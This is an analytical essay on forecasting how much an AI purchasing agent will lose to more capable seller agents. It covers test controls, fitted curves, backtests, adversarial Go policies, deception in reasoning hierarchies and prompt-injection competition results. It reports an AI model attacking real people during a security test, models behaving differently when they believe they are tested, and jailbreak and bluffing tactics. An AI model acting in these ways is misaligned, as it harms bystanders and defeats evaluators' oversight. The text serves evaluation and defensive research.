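Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A seller's agent that decides the purchasing firm is fictional might likewise lie more freely. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that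 attacking would harm real people. Believing that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

How often a model recognises tests does not show which way the bias runs. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's belief that it was being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

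The tester can measure the direction by copying peralice's method. The seller's agent bargains over the same set of orders twice, once with a line saying that this is a test and once without it. If it makes fewer false claims or asks for lower prices with the line, the firm should expect worse treatment in real trading than in the test. If nothing changes, being tested may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test both times. Using real catalogue pages and correspondence from past purchases would make the second explanation less likely.

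### How many more bargains the controls need

Each control compares two losses, which takes more data than measuring one. If the errors in the two losses are independent, the variance of their difference is twice that of a single loss. Detecting a $2.50 change in the loss then takes about 250 orders under each condition, compared with 125 for detecting a $2.50 loss. With 125 orders under each condition, the tester can detect only changes of about $3.50 or more.

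The tester can save money by running the controls with only the full-strength and weakest purchasing agents and leaving out the intermediate sellers. At 250 orders for each agent, a control adds 500 bargains. Running five controls would add 2,500, more than the 2,000 in the full grid (the simple scripted seller, a seller from another developer, a seller told to pursue its own gain, a reversed deadline and a line announcing the test). With five comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive can also reach about 23%, so the tester should decide in advance which controls matter most.

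If the budget covers only two controls, the best choices are the scripted seller and the seller told to pursue its own gain. The script is cheap because only the buyer's side needs a language model, and it separates the agent's own mistakes from losses that occur only against a capable seller. The second control tests whether the firm is relying on the seller's restraint, which could disappear with the seller's next update.

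## Fitting harm to the gap, forecasting, and checking the forecast on newer models

The controls can show that a capable seller causes much of the weakened agent's loss, but only at the few gaps the tester has created. To forecast the loss at other gaps, the tester fits a curve to the results. The firm should then check that curve against sellers whose results were not used to fit it.

### From a grid to a curve

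Suppose the tester counts how often the purchasing agent reveals its spending limit to a frontier seller. At full strength, the agent is level with the seller and reveals the limit in 10% of negotiations. This rises to 18% when the agent is weakened by 5 points on Epoch AI's index, and to 31% when it is weakened by 10. The firm wants to know how often the agent will reveal its limit when sellers are 14 points ahead, which is about a year away on the current trend.

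A straight line through the three results rises by 2.1 percentage points for each point of gap and reaches 39% at a gap of 14. Beyond 43 points it would pass 100%, which is impossible. A line through the log-odds avoids this:

logit(rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

Here *b* is the log-odds when the two agents are equal, and *k* is how much the log-odds rise for each extra point of gap. In the example, *b* = −2.2 and *k* = 0.14, so at a gap of 14 the log-odds are 0.14 × 14 − 2.2 = −0.24, which is a rate of 44%.

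Both lines pass close to all three results, so we can't tell from the data which is right. At 14 points the choice makes little difference, but at 28 points the straight line gives 68% and the log-odds line gives 85%. The forecast is safer if the tester also weakens the agent by 14 points, so that the gap of interest lies within the range tested. But such a large handicap may require a much smaller model, which would bring more side effects.

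The slope is uncertain too. If the data are consistent with any slope from 0.09 to 0.19, the forecast at 14 points ranges from 28% to 61%, even with the starting rate fixed at 10%.

Errors in measuring the gap make the slope too shallow on average. The three gaps in the example (0, 5 and 10) have a variance of 16.7. If each measurement has a standard error of two points, the errors add 4 to that variance, and the tester will find a slope about 81% (16.7/20.7) as steep as the true one. The forecast at 14 points then drops from 44% to about 38%, so the firm would think its agent is safer than it is.

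The tester can fit a straight line to the average money lost per order, although the firm's spending limit also caps that loss. Buying and selling need separate curves because the two roles fared so differently in the grid that Zhu and colleagues ran.

### A curve for attacks on language models

The fullest published example of such a curve concerns attacks rather than bargaining. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They had language models try to get other language models to comply with harmful requests. The first version of the study covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and a revised version covers more than 600, with 29 targets.

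Panfilov's team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics. The gap is the attacker's score in log-odds minus the target's. For an attacker that scores 85% and a target that scores 50%, the gap is about 1.7.

More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success was also associated with high scores on the social science parts of the exam. A seller's agent with an average overall score might therefore be unusually persuasive, which is another reason to measure the gap on a task-specific scale as well as a general one.

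For each target, the researchers fitted the same kind of line as in the purchasing example:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × (attacker − target) + *b*

The median slope was 1.73. Each extra unit of lead therefore multiplies the odds of a successful attack by e^1.73, or about 5.6.

The height of the curve is harder to pin down. The study gives a median *b* of −0.79, and putting that into the formula gives an equally capable attacker a success rate of 31%. But the study also describes equally capable attackers as highly effective, and the intercepts listed for individual targets are positive for 19 of 23 (leaving out the outliers discussed below). A positive intercept means that an equally capable attacker succeeds more than half the time. These statements would agree if −0.79 were the lead at which half the attacks succeed, so that the log-odds are 1.73 × (lead + 0.79). The two readings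 give very different rates:

| Attacker's lead | Success rate if −0.79 is the intercept | Success rate if −0.79 is the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| −1.7 | 2% | 17% |
| 0 | 31% | 80% |
| +1.7 | 90% | 99% |

The right-hand column fits the rest of the study better. If it is correct, a typical target is already at serious risk from an equally capable attacker, and a stronger attacker can add only another 19 percentage points. If the other column is correct, most of the danger comes from attackers more capable than the target. A firm that used this curve for its own agent would need to know which column is correct before it could predict how much the danger will grow next year.

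Borrowing the curve would be a mistake anyway, because two targets with the same MMLU-Pro score can have quite different curves. Four early Llama models, made by Meta, stayed robust against attackers much more capable than they were, probably because of stricter safety training, since their general ability wouldn't explain it. A firm therefore needs a curve for its own agent. The same problem can arise within a test if the smaller model that stands in for the purchasing agent had different safety training from the full-strength agent. In that case, the two models' results belong on different curves.

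MMLU-Pro scores are also nearing their maximum, which makes the exam less useful for measuring future gaps. If the purchasing agent already scores 90%, a seller's agent that scores 95% leads by only 0.75 in log-odds, and some of the remaining 5% may be questions with wrong answers in the key. Epoch AI's open-ended index is a better scale for future gaps, but a tester who uses it has to estimate a new slope, because a slope of 1.73 per unit of log-odds on one exam doesn't determine the slope per index point.

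### The direction of the forecast

Panfilov and colleagues used their results to forecast that a fixed attacker, such as a human red-teamer, will succeed less and less as targets become more capable. The purchasing agent, by contrast, is a fixed target that will face increasingly capable attackers.

Each individual curve follows a single target as the attackers change, which is the comparison the firm needs. A test with a weakened agent instead keeps one seller and varies the strength of the purchasing agent. The two kinds of curve match only if the equal-gap assumption holds. A tester with a full grid of pairings can draw both, one from a row and one from a column.

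A partner can also become more dangerous without a new model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power, against both ordinary models and models trained to resist attacks. Attackers' gains outpaced those from this training in all the models studied, though larger models trained this way might give defenders the advantage in the long run. So a chair maker could get more out of the same agent by paying for more attempts or longer reasoning. A forecast should state how much computing power it assumes the seller will use. Otherwise, the firm may blame a more capable model for losses caused by extra computing power.

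A success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or across several attempts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective kind of attack succeeded in 5 to 9% of attempts, depending on the target. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges found the result harmful. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. The true figure would be lower, because a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. Still, a tester who counts leaks per message will get a much lower curve than one who counts leaks per bargain, so the forecast has to use the same count as the data.

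### Testing a curve on models it has not seen

A curve that fits the models used to draw it may still predict the next model poorly. The usual safeguard is to fit the curve without some of the models, then compare its predictions with their actual results. Panfilov and colleagues did this with closed frontier models, whose weights are not public. In all of those pairings the attacker was weaker than the target, so even perfect predictions would not show what happens when the attacker is stronger, which is the case the purchasing firm cares about.

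To backtest a forecast, the forecaster picks a past date, uses only what existed then, and predicts what came later. Leaving models out at random is too easy a test, because the curve may then be fitted to models newer than the ones it predicts.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) reports backtests of this kind on 38 models. The backtests used an expanding window, which means the researchers fitted a method to the earliest models, predicted the next group, added that group to the data, and repeated. Each round measures the method's error on models it wasn't fitted to, and the errors from all the rounds show how reliable the method is.

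Some of their methods predicted benchmark scores in one step, from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, such as an Elo rating, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score on a particular benchmark.

The purchasing firm also forecasts in two steps. It uses the trend in Epoch AI's index to predict how far ahead sellers will be on a given date, then uses the curve from the grid to convert that lead into a loss. A backtest should measure the error in each step separately. If sellers improve faster than expected but losses at the resulting gap match the curve, the firm needs to revise when it expects each gap but can keep the curve.

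Some test windows in the study by Pimpale and colleagues were as short as two months. A method that predicts well two months ahead may do badly over a year, which is closer to the time a firm might keep the same purchasing agent. So the firm should backtest over the same length of time as the forecast it plans to rely on.

A few results from a new model can improve a forecast a great deal. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a method for predicting benchmark scores on 27 models released from early 2025 up to GPT-5.1. For each model, the researchers trained the method only on earlier models, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and had it predict the rest. Those few scores improved the predictions more than adding more earlier models to the training data did. This suggests that a firm should run some orders, even just 20 or 30, with a new seller's agent as soon as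 the agent comes out, though predicting benchmark scores is a different problem from predicting bargains.

A backtest should leave out one developer's models as well as a time period. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained a small model as a seller's agent by having it bargain with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. It then tested the agent against two other buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra from the same family and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One version, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, learned to refuse concessions. This worked on the OpenAI buyers but not on Claude, so a test with only OpenAI buyers would have missed the problem.

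The purchasing firm could make the same mistake if every seller in its backtest comes from one developer. If the curve predicts losses to newer sellers from the same family but not to newer sellers from another, the firm should use it only for sellers from that first family.

### Forecasts recorded before an attack

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) is the closest published work to a backtest for interacting agents. It studies groups of 12 agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, that monitor a computer system for security problems. In each interaction, two agents look at the same alert and choose whether to escalate it to a person or dismiss it. Their instructions reward matching choices. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, including its partners' choices.

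After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always vote to dismiss the alert. They wanted to use only records from before the attack to predict how often the remaining honest agents would then dismiss it.

The records show how likely an honest agent is to dismiss the alert when it remembers zero, one, two or up to five dismissals by its partners. An attack changes how many dismissals it is likely to remember. If honest agents dismiss with probability *m* and *c* of the 12 agents are attackers, the chance that any one remembered partner chose to dismiss is roughly

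((12 − *c*) × *m* + *c*) / 12

With four attackers and *m* = 0.65, this is about 0.77. Treating the five memories as independent draws with that probability gives the chance of each possible count. Averaging the recorded responses, weighted by those chances, gives a new value of *m*. The forecast is the value of *m* that this calculation leaves unchanged. If honest agents dismiss at that rate, the resulting memories lead them to keep dismissing at the same rate.

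Magistrali and Shani recorded three forecasts, with the rule for scoring them, before running the attacks.

| Attackers among the 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual results. That is impressive for a method whose response curve was fitted to peaceful records, although the researchers chose the type of model after seeing results for other numbers of attackers.

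The scoring rule was lenient because it required only two of the three measured rates to fall within five points of the forecast. The researchers point out that forecasting 65% every time would also have passed. A stricter test is to compare their method's errors with those of simpler methods, and it beat interpolation between the attack results they already had.

The forecasts were less accurate when conditions differed more from the original ones. In tests that included groups of 24 and 48 agents, the predictions were within five points of the measured rates but systematically too high, with the measured rates falling below the narrower prediction bands in eight of 12 conditions. When honest agents could read one another's reasons, their dismissal rates were also below the forecasts and hardly changed with the number of attackers. The forecasting method counted votes and did not model arguments.

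A curve for the purchasing agent has a similar limitation. It represents a better seller only as a larger lead in points, but next year's seller might use a kind of argument that no seller in the test used.

Magistrali and Shani varied the number of attackers but not their ability. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of a capability gap, in which researchers record a forecast for a fixed agent and then test it against more capable partners released later. So there is no direct evidence yet on how accurate forecasts from weakened agents are.

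### A backtest for the purchasing agent

A firm could run this missing backtest on its own agent. It would first freeze the exact version of the model, the instructions, tools and memory settings, the orders, and the program that records the results. The version matters because a small update can have a large effect. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, a single persuasive message with no follow-up succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and in 7.63% against Fable 5.1. If the firm's supplier made an update like that halfway through the backtest, the firm might attribute the extra losses to better sellers. A model with public weights is the safest choice because the firm can keep its own copy after the developer withdraws the original.

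The firm then records and dates its forecast before any stronger seller is available. The forecast should cover several possible leads, because nobody knows how large the next improvement will be. The firm should also record simple rival forecasts, so that it can see whether its curve predicts better than they do. The record might look like this for the share of bargains in which the purchasing agent reveals its limit.

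| Seller's lead | Log-odds curve | Straight line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 points | 31% | 30% | 10% |
| 14 points | 44% | 39% | 10% |

The record should also contain the range around each forecast, the number of bargains, the computing budget for each side, and the result that would count as a failure.

When a more capable model comes out, the firm measures the model's lead and has it sell to the full-strength purchasing agent. The firm also reruns the old seller on the same orders. If the old seller's leak rate is no longer about 10%, something besides the new model has changed, and the firm can't rely on the comparison until it finds out what.

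Suppose the new seller is 14 points ahead and the agent reveals its limit in 45% of 125 bargains. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the result clearly rules out "no change" but can't distinguish the log-odds curve from the straight line, whose forecasts differ by only five points. Telling them apart would take nearly 800 bargains, even if both forecasts were exact. That is probably not worth the money at a gap of 14 points, but it becomes important if the firm wants to use the same curve for a gap of 28.

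If the leak rate is only 15%, the forecast has failed. The new seller may be able to draw out the limit but have little inclination to do so. The firm can check this by telling the seller to pursue its own gain, as in the earlier control. If the rate then rises to 45%, the curve correctly predicted the seller's ability but not its usual behavior. If the rate stays at 15%, the more likely explanations are that the handicap introduced a weakness the full-strength agent doesn't have, or that equal gaps have different effects at different levels.

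One successful forecast is weak evidence, because the new model is only one sample from all the sellers the firm might meet. Running 800 bargains with it measures that model precisely but gives no information about the next. The firm should add each new result to the data, refit the curve, and record a new forecast, as in expanding-window forecasting.

The first check of a forecast need not take a year. Many older models are still available, so a tester can pretend the date is December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 plays the full-strength purchasing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 plays its weakened version, and the sellers in the first stage are models that existed then. The tester records a forecast from those pairings and then runs Opus 4.5 against models from 2026. One forecast to check is that Opus 4.5 buyers will pay about $2.45 extra on a $20 item, as Project Deal implies.

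A retrospective backtest is less convincing than a real forecast, because the tester already knows a lot about the newer models and might choose orders or settings that make the forecast look better. Fixing those choices before running any newer seller reduces the problem. Repeating the backtest from several starting dates would also help, since each date provides another set of later models to predict.

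A developer can run the real backtest before releasing a more capable model. It can test agents that businesses already use against the new model, compare the losses with forecasts recorded beforehand, and warn those businesses before sellers get access to the model. Because the developer has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, customers would have more reason to trust the findings if they had first given their own forecasts and orders to an independent tester.

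## Whether the same gap has the same effect at a higher level of capability

The firm's forecast assumes that its full-strength agent will lose as much to better sellers as the weakened agent loses to today's sellers. Existing models allow a partial check of this equal-gap assumption.

### What weakening the agent measures

As before, L(*a*, *p*) is the firm's expected loss when its purchasing agent has capability *a* and the seller's agent has capability *p*. Let β be the change in the loss when the purchasing agent gains one point, and σ the change when the seller's agent gains one. Normally β is negative and σ is positive. For a small change of *d* points,

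L(*a* − *d*, *p*) ≈ L(*a*, *p*) − *d* × β

L(*a*, *p* + *d*) ≈ L(*a*, *p*) + *d* × σ

The test measures the first quantity, but the firm wants the second. The two are equal only if σ = −β, meaning a point gained by the seller costs the firm exactly as much as a point gained by the buyer saves it.

Suppose each extra point for the purchasing agent saves the firm $3 an order, mostly through fewer arithmetic mistakes, while each extra point for the seller costs the firm only $1. Making the purchasing agent ten points weaker would add $30 to the firm's loss per order, but making the seller ten points stronger would add only $10, so the test would forecast three times the true increase.

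Subtracting the first line from the second gives the forecast's error, *d* × (β + σ). This is how much the loss changes when both agents improve by *d* points, and a tester can observe it directly by switching both agents to stronger models. In Liang and Xu's grid, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on both sides reduced the buyer's share of the gain by four percentage points. The handicap reduced it by only 2.7 points, so the assumption looks doubtful for that task.

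### A check with three models

The check needs three models equally spaced on the capability scale, here A, B and C, with scores of 80, 90 and 100. The prices below are invented, and each is the average for the same set of chair orders.

| | A sells | B sells | C sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys | $1,000 | $1,040 | $1,075 |
| B buys | $980 | $1,000 | $1,030 |
| C buys | $970 | $985 | $1,000 |

The seller is ten points ahead of the buyer in both sales, but the price falls from $1,040 when A buys from B to $1,030 when B buys from C, where both agents are more capable. Under the equal-gap assumption, the two prices would be the same.

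Suppose the firm's agent runs on C. The tester weakens it to B, pairs it with C, and forecasts that a seller scoring 110 will charge $1,030. If the price at a ten-point gap keeps falling by $10 a step, that seller will get only $1,020, so the forecast is too high. If A had paid B $1,020 instead of $1,040, the price would be rising by $10 a step, and the forecast would be too low if that trend continued.

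The tester should compare the raw prices, without subtracting the price that two equal agents agree on. That price may also change with capability, as it did in Liang and Xu's grid, so subtracting it at each level could hide a real change.

Unequal spacing can produce a false alarm. If B is really 12 points above A and C is only eight above B, the price will fall even if the assumption is true. Epoch AI's intervals are wide enough to make errors of this size plausible. Repeating the check with several sets of three models would help. A set with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would need a third model about nine points above Opus 4.5, which would probably come from a newer generation with different safety training.

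If the difference between the two prices has a standard deviation of $40 from order to order, detecting a $10 change takes about 125 orders. Even a precise result covers only levels up to C, though, and the firm is always forecasting for the next level up.

### Board games in which the ratio set the odds

Some of the best evidence for the assumption comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The programs differed in neural network size and training length, and snapshots of them played about 700 million matches.

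A program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the time, whether both programs were small or large. More exactly, in Jones's fit, Elo ratings rise by 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning under the Elo formula, and a tenfold advantage gives a 95% chance.

Jones points out that a simple game behaves almost the same way. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with 2,000 draws against 1,000 holds two thirds of the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. The chance is the same with 20 draws against 10. Hex may work like this if more computing power gives a program a bigger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

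In Hex, the equal-gap assumption roughly holds if capability is measured in doublings of computing power. It fails if capability is measured in raw computing power, because the same extra amount greatly improves a small program but hardly affects a large one. The assumption could likewise hold for the purchasing agent on one capability scale and fail on another. A ten-point lead on Epoch AI's index, for instance, may not have the same effect on bargains at every level of capability.

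The Hex programs were also unusually similar, since Jones trained them all with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Even with AlphaZero, the pattern can fail to hold. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) describes AlphaZero programs for four other games. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose smoothly with the size of the network. In Checkers and Oware, it rose at first, but the largest networks played worse than smaller ones.

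Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings than the largest programs, so the largest ones still had room to improve. Neumann and Gros found that positions near the end of the game are unusually common in the training data for Checkers and Oware. The largest networks became better at those positions and worse at early positions, which matter more. A tester who had seen only the smaller programs would have expected the bigger one to win.

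### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The equal-gap assumption also requires that one number per agent is enough to predict the result. Go provides a counterexample. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

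The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving the ring open to capture. Amateurs beat the attacker, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the attacker beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of ratings can correctly predict the winner of all three matchups. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve, but this one involved a program far better than any human.

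The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. A chair maker that knows which model the purchasing agent uses might be able to do something similar. It can often pay for access to that model and practise on it, though it would have to guess the firm's instructions. The firm could then lose heavily even if the chair maker's agent had no lead in general capability.

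Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting Go programs:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A final attacker won 90% of games using 26% of the defender's computing power. Another won 81% using less than 5%.
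- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer. Attackers beat that program with the same kind of trap.

The defences did make attacks require more resources, and letting the defender search longer also helped. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

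Exploitable players are also common outside Go. In a two-player game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent trained against frozen programs learned to beat each of them more than half the time. But the attackers' skill may be narrow. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained to attack a fixed defender did better against that defender and worse against others.

The tester can include this risk by adding a specialist seller. A current model could bargain with the full-strength purchasing agent a few hundred times, revising its tactics after each batch, and then sell to it on new orders. If the specialist gets $80 more per order than an ordinary seller with the same capability score, a forecast based only on the capability gap will miss most of the danger.

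### When one agent reasons more deeply than the other

A seller can also gain by predicting what the buyer will think. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, using agents that reason about others to different depths. An agent at depth −1 reacts to what happens without modelling anyone. A depth-0 agent assumes the other side is at depth −1, a depth-1 agent assumes it is at depth 0, and so on. An agent therefore has no correct model of an opponent deeper than itself.

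In the main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing that round. The depth-0 receiver treats the sender as either simply selfish or completely random. A selfish sender starts with an offer close to zero and raises it after a refusal, so the receiver can earn more by refusing. The receiver gains nothing by refusing a random sender, so it accepts whatever such a sender offers.

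A depth-1 sender can work all this out. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Every sequence of offers is equally likely from a random sender, so the low offers don't change the receiver's mind. The sender keeps 40 to 70% more than the receiver expects it to.

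Alon and colleagues had agents play a second game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Only the "row" player may know which of two payoff tables applies, and the "column" player has to infer it from the row player's moves. The game is a small version of the A-B-C check, because the deeper player is always exactly one level ahead.

| Depth of row player | Depth of column player | Deeper player's average lead in points per round |
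|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | About 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | About 4 |

At the bottom level, the column player reads the row player's moves correctly but gains almost nothing, because the best available result is roughly a draw. A depth-1 row player bluffs about which table applies and wins easily. A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and uses it against the row player. The same gap produces very different gains, although this is partly because the deeper player switches between the row and column roles.

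A shallower agent can limit its losses without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues' design, called aleph-IPOMDP, lets the agent detect suspicious behavior and threaten to stop cooperating (an IPOMDP is a mathematical model of agents that hold beliefs about one another). In the money-splitting game, the receiver checks whether the offers look typical of any type of sender it can imagine. For example, a long run of identical offers is suspicious from a supposedly random sender. The receiver also checks whether its total income is within the range it would expect from that sender. Once no type of sender passes both checks, it refuses every further offer.

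Refusing also costs the receiver money, but a sender that can predict the refusal has a reason to make better offers. In simulations, the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The alarm has to be neither too sensitive nor too lax. With strict settings, the receiver mistook truly random senders for deceivers and rejected good offers. Some settings cut the receiver's income by more than half even against a deceptive sender, and the best settings depended on the opponent. A deeper sender can also learn to stay just within the alarm's limits.

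The purchasing agent could follow a similar rule: when a seller's offers no longer fit any ordinary pattern, it stops negotiating and passes the order to a member of staff. If the rule works, the loss will level off at a smaller gap than a curve fitted to an unprotected agent predicts. The tester should therefore run the pairings with the rule in place and count how many honest sellers the agent turns away.

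### How much larger a player must be to gain an advantage

In Hex, doubling a program's computing power has about the same effect at every level, but a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath describes a setting where the advantage needed keeps growing. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (a 1991 working paper that became a journal article in 1993), two players repeat a game forever, and one wins what the other loses. Each chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move then helps determine the next state. More states give the machine more memory.

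Let the smaller machine have *n* states and the larger one Q(*n*). Ben-Porath proved that if

ln Q(*n*) / *n* → 0 as *n* grows,

then the larger player's advantage disappears. The average result approaches the value of the game played once, which is what each player can secure by mixing its moves at random in the best proportions. Being 1,000 times larger is not enough, and neither is having *n*¹⁰ states. To keep an advantage as *n* grows, the larger machine's size has to grow exponentially with the size of the smaller one.

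The smaller player protects itself by storing a random sequence of moves in its *n* states and repeating it. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with *n*, so an opponent without an exponential number of states can't prepare for them all. Ben-Porath also showed that a machine with more than about e^(*c* × *n* × ln *n*) states, for some constant *c*, can identify the smaller machine and then exploit it fully.

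In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) later found how many states a player needs to predict nearly every move of its opponent in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. If the opponent is a large machine with *n* states, the player needs roughly 2^*n* states. By that formula, it needs about a million states to predict a 20-state machine and about a trillion to predict a 40-state machine.

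If each doubling of states counts as one point, a machine that stays 1,000 times larger keeps a lead of about ten points, but its advantage shrinks to nothing as both machines grow. A test with small machines would then overstate the danger at higher levels. However, the result is about memory and assumes that each player chooses the best machine of its size. The result does not protect a purchasing agent that always opens at 80% of the list price and then splits the difference, because even a modestly capable seller can learn that pattern.

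### Floors and ceilings

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) argues that skill at a task improves with general ability only above some minimum level of ability, and only until the task leaves no room for improvement. In Hex, playing strength likewise rose steadily with computing power only between random and perfect play.

A handicap can make the purchasing agent too weak for the seller's skill to affect the result. If the agent can't tell which offers include delivery, it may pay $1,080 whether the seller is mediocre or excellent. The test would then show no extra harm from better sellers, even though the full-strength agent might lose more with every improvement in the seller. Before the main test, the tester should ask the weakened agent questions about a finished negotiation, such as what the last offer was and what it included. If the agent often gets these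 wrong, the tester should choose a milder handicap.

At the other extreme, a hard price limit caps the loss. Suppose a fair price is $1,000 and the firm's payment software rejects anything above $1,100. No seller, however capable, can overcharge by more than $100 an order. Similarly, in Ben-Porath's model, even a machine with one state can guarantee a minimum result by repeating its safest move forever.

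The limit has to be outside the agent, because a weak model may break a limit that is only in its instructions. A limit also doesn't cover late delivery, poor chairs or leaked information. If it is set too low, the firm will miss orders worth more than $1,100.

Price limits also complicate the forecast. If the weakened agent already pays $1,095, a wider gap can add only $5 before reaching the limit, and the curve will look flat. The tester should fit the curve to orders with a generous limit, then apply the real limit to the forecast. Comparing the result of A against B with that of B against C is informative only if all three models are above the floor and none of the prices is close to the cap.

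### Tactics that no current model can carry out

Weakening the purchasing agent does not make the seller more capable, so the test covers only tactics that today's sellers can use. It leaves out any new tactics that the full-strength agent will face from more capable sellers later.

The second game studied by Alon and colleagues shows how this can mislead a tester. Suppose no existing player reasons beyond depth 1. The tester weakens a depth-1 player to depth 0, pairs it with another depth-1 player, and sees it fall for the other player's bluff. But when a full-strength depth-1 player later faces a depth-2 opponent, it will be the one bluffing, and the opponent will see through the bluff and profit from it. The depth-1 player can't model such an opponent and attributes its moves to chance. The depth-2 opponent's tactic doesn't occur in any pairing of depth-0 and depth-1 players, so running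 more of those pairings would not reveal it.

Current models may be capable of tactics that nobody has seen yet. Researchers found the ring attack on Go programs by training an attacker to look for weaknesses, and human experts can carry it out once they know about it. A specialist seller may find such tactics today.

When a tactic is beyond today's models, the tester can sometimes give a model the information that the missing skill would have produced. For example, a current seller's agent could be allowed to read the purchasing agent's private reasoning before each offer, to stand in for a future seller's agent that can infer it from the conversation. This would show how much the firm loses when the seller knows its agent's reasoning, but not how likely a future seller's agent is to infer that reasoning or what else it might do.

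## Whether weaknesses found in a weak agent are those of a strong one

A test with a weakened purchasing agent produces a list of failures as well as a price. The agent may reveal its spending limit, overlook a delivery charge or believe a false claim about stock. The list helps the firm only if its full-strength agent has the same weaknesses.

Failure rates alone can't show whether a weak agent and a strong one have the same weaknesses. Suppose the weakened agent makes a costly mistake in 30% of bargains, a mid-sized version in 20% and the full-strength agent in 10%. The weakened agent's mistakes could all be in arithmetic, while the full-strength agent's all come from trusting the seller too much. Correcting the arithmetic would then do nothing for the full-strength agent. So the tester has to check whether the agents fail in the same ways, and separately measure how the failure rate changes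 with capability.

Most of the evidence on both comes from prompt injections, because researchers can replay an injection word for word on another model, which is harder to do with a bargain.

### Which failures two agents share

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that produced the largest collection of such attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

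The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 of these that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81% on the other models. But none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

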